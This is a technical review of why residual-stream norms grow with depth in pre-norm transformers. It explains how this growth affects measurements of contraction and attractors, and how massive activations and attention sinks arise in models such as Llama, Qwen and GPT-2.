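# Residual-stream norm growth and the choice of distance in measuring contraction in transformers

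## The residual stream, its normalization, and what contraction means

A transformer is a neural network that represents each token of its input (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers, which each layer updates in turn. This vector is the token's residual stream. Its value after a given layer is the token's state, and the sequence of states from the first layer to the last is a trajectory. Several research groups have measured the distance between trajectories at each layer. Some report that the trajectories move closer together, as if toward an attractor, which is a state or set of states that nearby trajectories approach and return to after being displaced.

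In most current models, the Euclidean length (norm) of the residual-stream state grows with depth, but every layer computes from a copy of the state rescaled to a fixed length. Two trajectories can therefore move apart in Euclidean distance while their directions become more similar, so whether a measurement shows contraction can depend on the distance used.

### The pre-norm update

Each layer of a transformer contains two blocks. An attention block gathers information from the states of several tokens (in a language model, the token itself and those before it). An MLP block, also known as a feed-forward block, transforms each token's vector separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe both blocks as reading from the residual stream and adding their output back to it. The vector that a block adds is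 its write. For one token, a layer does the following arithmetic:

m = h(ℓ) + Attn(N(h(ℓ)))

h(ℓ+1) = m + MLP(N(m))

Here h(ℓ) is the state after layer ℓ, m is the intermediate vector between the two blocks, and N is a normalization. The attention block also takes in the normalized states of earlier tokens, which this notation leaves out. Both lines have the same form, so a single line can stand for either:

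h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + f(N(h(ℓ)))

This is the pre-norm design, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) give it as the update rule of the Llama family of open models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They count each block as a step, so L layers make 2L steps. Other researchers count each layer as a step, which changes the growth rate per step by a factor of two.

The state is therefore the sum of the token's embedding, which is the vector it starts with, and every write so far. A block can erase what an earlier block added only by adding the opposite vector.

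### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Two operations commonly fill the place of N. For a vector x with d coordinates, whose mean is μ and whose standard deviation is σ, the older one is

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

The gain γ and the shift β are vectors that the model learns in training, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. RMSNorm, the choice in Llama and Mistral models, leaves out the mean and the shift. With its gain, as in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it reads

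RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d) = ‖x‖/√d

Sun and colleagues drop the gain γ from their formula because a linear map follows every RMSNorm, and one can multiply γ into that map's weights. The formula then gives √d · x/‖x‖, a vector with the direction of x and length √d.

LayerNorm has nearly the same geometry as RMSNorm. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024), Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli show that subtracting the mean removes the component of x along the vector (1, 1, …, 1), and that dividing by σ scales the remainder to length √d. Subtracting the mean makes little difference in practice, because the hidden vectors of the seven language models they examined already had, on average, almost no component along that direction, whether the model used LayerNorm or RMSNorm.

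If x doubles in length, both operations return the same result, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A block therefore computes its write without information about the state's length.

N normalizes a copy of the stored state, and the block computes its write from that copy and adds the write to the unnormalized original. Gupta and colleagues measured vectors before and after each normalization while passing one million tokens of Wikipedia text through their seven models. The norms of the stored vectors grew with depth, most extremely in GPT-J 6B and Pythia 6.9B. The normalized copies had norms near √d (64 for a model with 4,096 coordinates), which the gain and shift changed only slightly. The spread of norms across tokens was also 10 to 100 times smaller in the copies than in the originals.

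The model applies one more normalization after the last block. The output head, a linear map, then turns the normalized state into scores for the next token. The trajectory's endpoint is the state just before this normalization. Its length, like that of every earlier state, has no direct effect on the scores.

Not every transformer uses pre-norm, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* assigns it to "all modern LLMs". The original transformer of 2017 normalized the sum, N(h + f(h)), which is the post-norm design, so its stored state has a fixed length, up to the learned gain and shift. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists some recent exceptions: Gemma 2 and GLM-4 normalize both the input and the output of each block (peri-norm), and OLMo 2 normalizes only the output, as h + N(f(h)). *LayerRoPE* groups OLMo 2 with the post-norm models, and the *Guide* prints OLMo 2's formula as that of the original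 transformer. The difference between the two designs matters for measuring distances, because the stored state in OLMo 2, as in the peri-norm models, is still an unnormalized sum that can grow. These models can therefore have the same problem with distances as pre-norm models.

### Depth as time

The update has the form of a difference equation, so the layer index can be treated as time. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats the update as an Euler step of size one for a differential equation in which the tokens are particles and attention is the force between them. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) keeps the steps discrete and describes each one by its Jacobian, the matrix that gives a layer's response to a very small change in its input.

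The reading makes a body of theory available, including a precise definition of contraction. In *Flowing Through Layers*, Fein-Ashley (2025) proves that, in the continuous limit of many layers, perturbations decay exponentially with depth if the update satisfies a one-sided Lipschitz condition with a negative constant. Roughly, this condition means that the update moves any two states closer together. Trained models do not appear to meet it for ordinary Euclidean distance. Fernando and Guitchounts computed Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B and found expanding directions at every depth. These directions were least common in the middle layers of Llama, but even there they made up 17 to 30 percent of the total.

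Farid says the analogy with a physical system is weak in that each transformer layer has its own weights, whereas a pendulum obeys the same law at every moment. A textbook fixed point is a state that one map F sends to itself, but a transformer has no single F that is applied repeatedly. Layer 21 may move a state a long way even if layer 20 would leave it unchanged.

How much this matters in a trained network is partly an empirical question. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports replacing the separate layers of DINOv2, an image model, with a few blocks applied repeatedly. Three such blocks reached 83.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet classification, against 84.5 percent for the original, which is good evidence that stretches of layers perform similar operations. However, the replacement also received a learned vector that marked the current depth. Adding this vector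 raised accuracy from 72.7 to 75.2 percent in the paper's step-by-step comparison, so the rule still changed with depth to some extent.

The other limit is the number of layers in a forward pass, which Farid puts at between 6 and about 100. The classical definitions of an attractor and of a Lyapunov exponent, the long-run rate at which neighboring trajectories separate, describe behavior as time goes to infinity. Only finite-depth versions make sense for a transformer: an attractor becomes a set of states that trajectories approach over a stated range of layers, and a Lyapunov exponent becomes an average rate of growth or decay over that range. Slow effects do not have time to finish. A displacement that shrinks by 5 percent at every layer would vanish in an endless run, but after 32 layers it still has about a fifth of its initial size.

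### Contraction and the four comparisons

Let D be a distance, let a and b be the two things under comparison, and let m be a later layer than ℓ. Contraction from ℓ to m means that

D(a(m), b(m)) / D(a(ℓ), b(ℓ)) < 1

and expansion means that the ratio exceeds one. If D carries a constant factor, the factor cancels. A factor that varies with depth, such as division by the norm of the state at each layer, does not cancel, and it can carry the ratio from one side of one to the other.

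The definition also leaves open what a and b are. Papers on transformers use "contraction", "convergence" and "clustering" for at least four different pairs.

**Two inputs at the same layer.** Contraction can also be studied by running two different texts through the model and measuring the distance between their states at each layer. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) do this in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* for groups of short prompts about animals, vehicles and emotions, after averaging the states of all tokens in each prompt. Their convergence index is the mean Euclidean distance between groups minus the mean distance within a group. It peaks in middle-to-late layers, which they call consistent with attractor-like dynamics. But the index is a difference taken at one layer, so it measures how well the groups separate, which can improve whether or not the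 members of each group move closer together. If every distance doubled from one layer to the next, a positive index would double too, even though the ratio defined above would be two, which indicates expansion.

**A displaced copy against the original.** The researcher runs the same input twice, alters the state at some layer in the second run, and follows the gap between the two runs. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) moved states of Llama 3.1 8B to points on a grid in the plane spanned by the two directions along which the states varied most, and reported attractor-like recovery in the lower layers. Of the four comparisons, this one is closest to the definition of an attractor because it tests whether the displaced state returns. Jacobians and finite-time Lyapunov exponents describe the same comparison in the limit of very small displacements. They may not predict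 the response to the larger displacements on the grid, because a network may undo a displacement of one size and amplify another.

For DINOv2, *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* reports the cosine similarity between each state and the final state of the same trajectory. The curves are S-shaped and level off near one. They must end at exactly one because the final state is compared with itself, so only the shape of the approach is informative. Even a steady approach is weak evidence of attraction. If every block added the same vector v to every state, each trajectory would move closer to its endpoint by ‖v‖ at every step, but the Euclidean distance between any two trajectories, including an original and a displaced copy, would never change. In the paper's separate displacement test, altered trajectories bend back toward the originals on average, which is stronger evidence for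 its claims about attractors.

The same paper uses directions instead of raw states because growing norms supposedly rule out any Euclidean notion of convergence. This claim is somewhat too strong, because although a state whose norm keeps growing cannot settle at a point, two trajectories can both grow in norm while the Euclidean distance between them falls.

Most of the mathematical work on clustering compares the tokens of one sequence with each other. The tokens interact through attention, and in simplified models they gather into one or a few groups. Normalization affects how fast they gather. In the post-norm model of *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025), the tokens stay on a sphere, while under pre-norm they move freely and only attention uses normalized copies of them. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (2025) shows that under pre-norm, the speed at which a token turns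 is divided by its norm. Tokens therefore turn more slowly as their norms grow, which makes the late stages of clustering slower than under post-norm.

Trained networks need not follow the simplified models. Farid measured the alignment of tokens in GPT-2 on 20 prompts, using the length of the average of their unit vectors, which equals one when all tokens point the same way. With random weights, this length rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, much as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87, so the tokens pointed in similar directions throughout and were not drawing together. Token alignment also does not measure whether two different texts, or a displaced copy and its original, approach each other.

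### A pair of states that moves both ways

After fixing the comparison, we still have to choose a distance. In a simplified example with two inputs and a residual stream with only two coordinates, the states after some layer are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Later blocks add (4, 3) to the first and (3, 4) to the second, which gives (5, 3) and (3, 5).

| | Earlier layer | Later layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
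| Norm of each state | 1 | 5.83 | 5.83 |
| Euclidean distance | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| Angle | 90° | 28.1° | 0.31 |
| Cosine distance (1 − cosine of the angle) | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The pair expanded by Euclidean distance, which doubled, but contracted by angle, which fell to less than a third of its earlier value. Cosine distance depends only on the angle, yet it shrank by a factor more than twice as large. The next block receives the RMSNorm copies, which, without the gain, were 2 apart at the earlier layer and are 0.69 apart at the later one. The residual stream still carries the unnormalized vectors.

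## Why residual norms grow with depth

Pre-norm places almost no limit on the length of the state, because the blocks and the output head receive only a normalized copy of it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) therefore calls residual magnitude close to free in the forward direction, although it does affect the backward pass, which carries the training signal. Without a limit, the norm could rise or fall with depth. In trained models it mostly rises, partly because adding vectors tends to produce longer ones and partly because training makes later blocks add larger vectors to the state.

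### Measurements in trained models

In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, the norm of the residual stream grew by a factor of about 1.045 per layer between layers 5 and 41, according to measurements made in 2023 on several dozen short texts. This average excludes the first token, whose norm is extreme and follows a different curve. On a logarithmic scale, the norm forms almost a straight line over these layers, which indicates roughly exponential growth. In the small version of GPT-2, by contrast, the curve bends upward even on a logarithmic scale, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI the norm falls near the end.

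Papers from 2025 and 2026 find the same general pattern in newer models. *Peri-LN* (2025) tracks the variance of the state's coordinates during training. In pre-norm models, this variance rises linearly with depth when the weights are random, and exponentially after training. *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also finds exponential growth across the layers of pre-norm models with 1.3 billion parameters. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) plots a rapid rise for Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school math problems from GSM8K.

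The growth rate depends on whether it is measured by variance or by norm. If the coordinates have a mean near zero, the squared norm is the variance times the number of coordinates, so when the norm grows by 4.5 percent per layer, the variance grows by 9.2 percent. If the variance grows linearly with depth, the norm grows as the square root of depth.

One published pair of values looks more exact than these curves but is not usable. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean norm of 9.26 at layer 0 and 941.86 at layer 31 for LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has only 16 layers. The numbers may belong to Llama 3.1 8B, which the paper also studies and which has 32 layers, but this is a guess. The layer count matters because a hundredfold rise is about 16 percent growth per layer over 31 steps but about 36 percent over 15. The graph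 that the paper cites for norm growth doesn't show which model the numbers belong to, because its caption describes the mean distance of harmful prompts from their center.

### What a single write does to the norm

Let h be the state and f a block's write. The squared norm of the sum is

‖h + f‖² = ‖h‖² + 2⟨h, f⟩ + ‖f‖²

where ⟨h, f⟩ is the inner product, which is positive if the two vectors point in broadly the same direction and zero if they are orthogonal. Let r = ‖f‖/‖h‖ be the relative size of the write, and let c be the cosine of the angle between f and h. Dividing by ‖h‖² and taking the square root gives the growth factor

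g = ‖h + f‖/‖h‖ = √(1 + 2rc + r²)

The term r² is positive, so an orthogonal write lengthens the state. A write shortens the state only if its cosine with the state is below −r/2. For example, a write half as long as the state would have to be at an angle of more than 104 degrees to it. This would rarely happen by chance, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost orthogonal. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, conclude that addition alone biases the norm upward unless the writes systematically oppose the state.

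Very different writes can produce the growth seen in GPT-2 XL. If a layer's combined write points exactly along the state, it needs only 4.5 percent of the state's norm to increase that norm by a factor of 1.045, and it leaves the state's direction unchanged. An orthogonal write has to be about 30 percent as long as the state, because √(1 + 0.303²) = 1.045, and it turns the state by 17 degrees. A write of 20 percent produces the same growth if its cosine with the state is 0.13. Norms alone therefore don't determine how much each layer changes the state's direction.

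Liu and colleagues attribute exponential growth to writes that are approximately aligned with the state, but their formula for the growth factor, √(1 + r²), applies to orthogonal writes. For a write with 30 percent of the state's norm, the formula gives a growth factor of 1.044, whereas a fully aligned write of that size would give 1.3.

### Square-root, linear and exponential growth

How much the state grows over many layers depends on whether the writes keep a fixed length or grow with the state. The table shows four idealized cases. The state starts with length one, and fixed-length writes also have length one.

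| Writes | Norm after n writes | Growth factor at the 40th write |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, orthogonal to the state | √(1 + n) | 1.012 |
| Fixed length, aligned with the state | 1 + n | 1.025 |
| Fixed fraction r of the state's norm, orthogonal | (1 + r²)^(n/2) | √(1 + r²), as at every write |
| Fixed fraction r of the state's norm, aligned | (1 + r)^n | 1 + r, as at every write |

Networks with random weights are close to the first case. Every block receives an input of the same length, so the writes have about the same expected length at every depth, and their directions are largely unrelated. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) shows that the sum of L independent random vectors of length one has an expected squared norm of L, because the inner products cancel on average. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024)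 and *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) analyze untrained transformers in more detail and also find that the variance grows linearly with depth.

In GPT-2 XL, the total norm growth would not be enough to tell a square-root law from an exponential one. Growth of 4.5% per layer compounds to a factor of 8.3 over 48 layers. The sum of 48 orthogonal writes of equal length is √48, or 6.9, times as long as one write, and the total growth could also reach 8.3 if the initial embedding were somewhat shorter than one write.

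Between layers 5 and 41 of GPT-2 XL, the norm follows a nearly straight line on the logarithmic plot, which supports the exponential law over the square-root law. Under the square-root law, growth would slow from about 10 percent per layer at layer 5 to 1.2 percent at layer 41, and the norm would rise by a factor of 2.9 between these layers. At a constant 4.5 percent per layer, it would rise by a factor of 4.9. *Peri-LN* finds that variance grows linearly with depth at the start of training, as the square-root law implies, so models appear to acquire the exponential curve as they train.

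### Uneven growth in Llama and Qwen

The residual norm can grow smoothly even when the layers' writes change a lot. For each layer of Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues measured the write's size relative to the state and its cosine with the state. The relative size is fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle, most of all for attention blocks, and rises again in the last few layers. The writes seem to grow in length with depth, but more slowly than the state.

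The cosine is near zero in the first layer, positive for a stretch, mostly negative through the rest of the first half, and positive in the second half. The researchers interpret a negative cosine as erasing existing content and a positive one as strengthening it. They caution that a model may store many features in overlapping directions, which would make this interpretation less clear, and that when a write both erases content and adds new content, its cosine reflects only the erasure.

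A write with a negative cosine to the state can still lengthen it. If the write has 40 percent of the state's norm and a cosine of −0.1, the norm grows by a factor of √(1 − 0.08 + 0.16), or about 1.04. A write with 10 percent of the norm and a cosine of +0.35 gives exactly the same factor. These values are invented, but they illustrate a difference between the two halves of Llama 3.1 70B. In the first half, large writes can lengthen the state while partly opposing it, whereas in the second half smaller writes lengthen it by pointing partly along it.

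The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 behave similarly. In the Qwen 3 models, the relative size of late writes is steadier, particularly in the 14B version, and in Qwen 3 32B the early layers contribute less than the late ones. A single growth rate therefore summarizes the middle of GPT-2 XL reasonably well, but it may not describe other models, or the first and last layers of any model.

### Why the writes grow

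Each block reads a normalized copy of the residual stream, so writes can grow with depth only if the parameters of later blocks produce larger outputs from inputs of equal length. Measurements of GPT-2 XL support this fairly directly. The matrices its attention heads write through grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention writes. When its MLP blocks receive random inputs of one fixed length, their outputs also grow between layers 30 and 43, at about the rate of the real MLP writes, though they are several times larger than those writes.

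Training may produce such parameters because later blocks must write more to have the same influence. *Transformers Get Stable* notes that in a pre-norm network with writes of constant size, later blocks affect the output much less than early ones. For example, an orthogonal write of length one turns a state of length one by 45 degrees. After 39 such writes, the square-root law gives the state a norm of √40, and the next write turns it by only 9 degrees.

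Franke and colleagues argue that a block needs an output of length about √L to overwrite a sum of L unit writes. If every block did this, each would double the squared norm and so increase the norm by 41 percent. The norm in GPT-2 XL grows far more slowly, so its blocks do not overwrite the state on this scale. Still, for blocks to have any constant degree of influence, their writes must stay in constant proportion to the state, which makes the norm grow exponentially with depth rather than with the square root of depth.

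Weight decay, which penalizes large weights in the training of most language models, works against this. Csordás and colleagues and Figliolia and Millidge both expect it to limit the size of late layers' writes. Franke and colleagues suggest that the learned gain γ of the normalization gets around the penalty by supplying the extra scale. Figliolia and Millidge note, in discussing post-norm, that developers usually exempt such gains from weight decay. *LayerRoPE* finds that standard language models encode depth in the magnitude and direction of these gains, which makes Franke and colleagues' suggestion plausible.

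The idea that later blocks must write larger updates to influence the growing state explains norm growth better in GPT-2 XL than in Llama 3.1 70B. In the second half of Llama's layers, the updates become smaller relative to the state, but Csordás and colleagues show that removing these layers still changes the model's predictions. Late blocks can evidently affect the output even though they change the state's direction less than early blocks do.

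Another explanation is that writes compound when they are correlated with the state. A block takes the state as its input, so its output may easily point in a similar direction, and Figliolia and Millidge say that this correlation is strong early in training. Exponential growth also requires the writes to grow in proportion to the state. If aligned writes have a fixed length, the norm rises only linearly, as in the second row of the table.

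An early version of Figliolia and Millidge's architecture multiplied every write by the current norm. The part of each write that pointed along the state then acted as a gain slightly above one. These gains compounded across layers, and training became highly unstable. This shows that correlated writes can cause exponential growth when they are multiplied by the norm, which an ordinary pre-norm model does not do.

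Evidence from trained models is mixed on whether norms grow because the writes align with the state. In GPT-2 XL, the writes are too short to produce 4.5 percent growth if orthogonal to the state, so they must point partly in its direction. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosines between the writes and the state are mostly negative for much of the first half of the network, so alignment can't explain the growth there, though it may in the second half.

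According to a third account, old content is easier to overshadow than to cancel. To cancel a vector, a block must add its exact opposite, but the block reads a normalized copy of the state, which shows the vector's direction and its share of the state but not its length. A block whose parameters cancel the vector exactly when the state has norm 100 will remove only 80 percent of it at norm 125 and overshoot by 25 percent at norm 80.

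Larger new writes avoid this problem because they reduce the relative size of everything written before. At 4.5 percent growth per layer, an old vector's length relative to the state's halves about every 16 layers. By the end of GPT-2 XL, the original embedding would be about an eighth as long as the state. Training might favor growth for this reason, but the evidence is indirect, and the negative cosines in Llama suggest that blocks cancel existing content to some extent. The difficulty of cancellation depends on how predictable the norm is at a given layer.

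### The spread of norms within a layer

Norm growth from layer to layer is distinct from the norm's variation across inputs at one layer. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured the variation across inputs in seven models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Averaged over the layers, the standard deviation of the norm was only 2.3 to 3.6 percent of its mean.

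Some concentration of this kind is expected in vectors with many coordinates, because the squared norm sums thousands of terms whose random fluctuations tend to average out. For d independent, normally distributed coordinates, the relative spread of the norm would be about 1/√(2d), or 1.1 percent when d is 4,096. The measured spreads were two to three times this baseline. Guda also credits the normalization at every layer with constraining the norm, but in a pre-norm model that can't be the direct cause, because the stored state stays unnormalized.

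The sample was also narrow: the last token of 40 prompts, most of which were simple questions with nearly identical instructions to answer in one word. Figliolia and Millidge studied a much wider range of tokens in their own pre-norm models. They sorted the states at each layer into 32,000 groups by direction and compared the norms within each group. The 10th percentile was between 72 and 81 percent of the group's mean, and the 90th percentile was between 121 and 130 percent. So even states that point in similar directions can differ in norm by 20 to 30 percent.

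These results are compatible, since states at the same position in almost identical prompts should resemble each other more than states from ordinary text. The models also differ in size, with 900 million parameters in Figliolia and Millidge's and up to 70 billion in Guda's. The wider spread is more relevant to the cancellation argument, because one set of weights has to serve all tokens. A block that relied on the average norm would often leave a fifth or more of the unwanted content in place, or overshoot by a similar amount.

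Neither result means that the norm is roughly constant over a trajectory. At GPT-2 XL's growth rate, a spread of 2.5 percent equals just over half a layer of growth, and a spread of 25 percent equals about five layers. Over the whole network, the same rate multiplies the norm by eight. Guda's finding supports treating the norm as nearly the same across similar prompts at one layer, but not across layers.

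### Networks designed to limit growth

Several groups have built networks in which the norm grows less, which partly tests these explanations. The norm-agnostic network (NAG) of Figliolia and Millidge stores the direction of the state and its norm separately. Each block computes an output from the direction. The network removes the part of this output parallel to the state, rescales the rest to a standard length, and multiplies it by the current norm, a learned number α, and an input-dependent factor m between zero and one. The norm grows by a factor of exactly √(1 + α²m²) per block. At the start of training, α is 1/√l for layer l, which reproduces the square-root law if m is one.

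They trained five such networks, with 18 to 40 layers, alongside ordinary pre-norm networks of the same size. All had 900 million parameters, with 150 million active for each token, and were trained on 50 billion tokens of text. In the 18-layer pair, NAG's norm was about 120 times smaller than the ordinary network's. NAG had a lower training loss at every depth, by the widest margin in the deepest networks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, NAG raised accuracy from 50.8 to 51.7 percent with 18 layers and from 51.5 to 53.4 percent with 40. It did better on some of the other benchmarks and worse on others.

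The total angle the state turned through also grew almost in proportion to depth in NAG, while in the ordinary networks it leveled off. This agrees with the claim that a large state norm reduces the influence of later blocks. It is weaker evidence about what makes the norm large, because NAG changes several things at once. It removes the aligned part of each write, as a test of the correlation account would require, but it also fixes the norm of each write before scaling and lets the network learn the stream's initial norm.

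NAG also multiplies the output scores by the final norm, which an ordinary pre-norm network discards. This change may matter even more. A larger norm makes NAG's predictions more confident, so the norm could stay small partly because a large one would make them overconfident. The factor of 120 therefore doesn't measure how much of the ordinary growth came from correlated writes.

Franke and colleagues' approximately normalized network, anGPT, limits growth by replacing the sum h + f with a weighted average, (1 − α)h + αf, where f has length one and α is a learned weight. If h also has length one and the two are independent, the expected squared norm of this average is 1 − 2α + 2α², which is 0.82 for α = 0.1. The network then multiplies the average by a constant that restores the expected length to one. An earlier design, nGPT, instead rescales every state to exactly length one.

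In models with half a billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, the norm rose with depth in the ordinary network, rose less in anGPT, and stayed fixed in nGPT. anGPT also converged up to 40 percent faster than an ordinary GPT with normalized attention queries and keys. However, anGPT also used bounded weights and no weight decay, so the faster training can't be attributed to the smaller norm alone.

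The weighted average also reduces all old content by the same fraction at each step, whatever its norm. An ordinary sum can do this only with information about the norm. Networks that use the weighted average train well, so they evidently do not need a growing norm to make room for new content. But because the design itself fixes the norm, this result can't show that the difficulty of cancellation causes growth in ordinary networks.

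*Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* tests a smaller change. It suppresses the writes of deeper layers early in training and phases them in gradually, so that the shallow layers can settle first. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, this made the norm grow more slowly and closer to linearly with depth. The paper attributes the steep growth in ordinary models to all layers changing at once while their inputs are still unstable. The difference persists after the early intervention ends, which suggests that the growth rate depends partly on the course of training, not on pre-norm alone.

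## Attention sinks and tokens with extreme norms

The growth rate of 4.5 percent per layer in GPT-2 XL excludes the first token because, in many language models, that token's state becomes hundreds or thousands of times as long as the others within a few layers and keeps that length through most of the network. Almost all of the length comes from a few coordinates, whose values are called massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* quotes one threshold from earlier work, which counts a value as massive if it is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median at that layer.

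An attention sink is a pattern in the attention weights, not in the state. Each head in an attention block must divide a total weight of one among the tokens it can read, even when none of them is relevant. In that case, many heads give most of the weight to the first token, which is often a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that the software puts before every text. In most pretrained models, the same tokens have massive activations and act as sinks, but either can occur without the other.

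### The life cycle of a massive activation

Sun and colleagues tracked the largest coordinates of the state and the output of each block through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early "step-up" blocks write extreme values into a few coordinates of a few tokens. These values persist in the residual sum because the intermediate blocks write 100 to 1,000 times less into the same coordinates. Near the end, one or more "step-down" blocks return the coordinates to the normal range by writing values of similar size and opposite sign.

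The table gives the block numbers for four Qwen models. Odd numbers are attention blocks and even numbers are feed-forward (MLP) blocks.

| Model | Number of blocks | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

The cancellation takes place in block 62 of 64 in Llama 2 7B, blocks 78 and 79 of 80 in Llama 2 13B, and block 64 of 64 in Llama 3 8B. In Llama 3 8B, the massive activation therefore lasts until the last write before the endpoint.

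The step-up blocks work like quadratic amplifiers. A feed-forward block in these models multiplies two linear projections of its input, after passing one of them through a smooth nonlinearity. For the tokens in question, the nonlinearity changes almost nothing, so the output depends on the square of the input. In an affected coordinate k, it is approximately

output(k) ≈ λ(k) · (s · x)²

where x is the normalized copy of the state, s is a direction of length one, and λ(k) is a very large number. Since x has length √d, this equals λ(k) · d · cos²θ, where θ is the angle between x and s. (Sun and colleagues print √d · cos θ here, which drops the square.) All the affected coordinates have nearly the same s, so they spike together and in nearly fixed ratios. A token whose state does not point along s triggers none of them.

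The first token points along s because of its position. It can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map turns its state toward s. When Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item in first position, between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of the items developed massive activations, depending on the model. Periods and newlines can also develop them later in a text, because they attend mostly to themselves in some early heads.

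Two other experiments examine the role of the residual stream in massive activations. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that without residual connections, massive activations still emerge in early layers but largely fail to propagate. This supports the account of how they persist. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) divides the residual stream in two. Blocks can write to and erase from one stream but can only add to the other, and only the add-only stream feeds the output. Massive activations still form, so they do not seem to be a workaround for having a single shared stream.

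Massive activations are probably easier to cancel than other content from earlier blocks. Their values are nearly the same in every text, so a late block can learn what to subtract.

Late cancellation is not universal. In the pre-norm baseline of *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026), massive activations emerge after the seventh layer and are still rising just before the output. The ratio of the BOS norm to the average norm of the other tokens can also fall without cancellation. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that this ratio drops from above 1,000 to below 10. The BOS norm levels off or declines late in the network, but the ratio falls mostly because the average norm of the other tokens rises sharply. The gap opens differently in Gemma 7B, where all tokens start with large norms and the norms of tokens other than BOS then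 shrink.

### Why normalization makes the state nearly constant

Suppose a state has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest of size about 1. The ordinary coordinates together have a norm of about 64, and the whole state has a norm of about 1,002. RMSNorm rescales the state to length 64, which reduces the large coordinate to 63.9 and each of the others to about 0.06. In an ordinary state, the others would have stayed near 1. Normalization therefore shrinks everything specific to this token about sixteenfold, and the next block receives an almost fixed vector.

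The result is the same with several massive coordinates as long as their ratios are fixed, which they nearly are. If two tokens have the same massive coordinate and their states are otherwise orthogonal, their cosine similarity in this example is 0.996. Sun and colleagues measured similar values in Llama 2 7B, where the cosine similarities between the affected tokens' states were close to one after the step-up block. The states had pointed in varied directions before it.

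This also explains why massive activations and sinks tend to occur together. A head's attention weights depend on how closely the query, a vector computed from the reading token, matches the key, a vector computed from each available token. A nearly constant input gives a nearly constant key, which usually lies in a space of one or two dimensions. This key can then become the head's default target if the head's queries stay close to it.

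### Suppressing one without the other

Models can form sinks without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and changed one part of the design or training at a time. Lower perplexity in the table means better prediction. A head counts as having a sink if it gives, on average, more than 30 percent of its attention to a single position in the first half of the text.

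| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
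| Input-dependent gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

The three changes to normalization greatly reduce massive activations but leave sinks at about the usual level or above it. Training only on predictions with a long context makes sinks much rarer but increases the largest activation tenfold. The gate suppresses both, perhaps because it gives heads another way to contribute nothing. Perplexity hardly changes in any of these models, so neither phenomenon appears necessary for good predictions. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites another case, in which a change to the training signal on one path through attention suppressed massive activations but not sinks.

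These results concern models trained under the changed conditions. A model that has already learned to use massive activations may still depend on them. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) tested this by clamping the three coordinates with the largest activations after every layer, either to zero or to their median for that layer. In Llama-3-8B, average attention to the BOS token fell from 0.675 to 0.049. Attention to the current and previous tokens barely changed, so the freed weight spread over the rest of the text. The sinks survived the same intervention in GPT-2, where average attention to them went from 0.547 to 0.550, and in Pythia-410m, where it went from 0.640 to 0.713.

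Li attributes the difference to architecture, since Llama uses RMSNorm while GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm. This is only a plausible guess, because the comparison covers three models that also differ in size and in how they encode position. The test used eight sequences, and GPT-2 and Pythia may carry the relevant signal in more than three coordinates. Clamping also raised prediction loss in all three models, from between 3.2 and 3.8 to between 8.3 and 14.1, while clamping random coordinates added at most 0.18.

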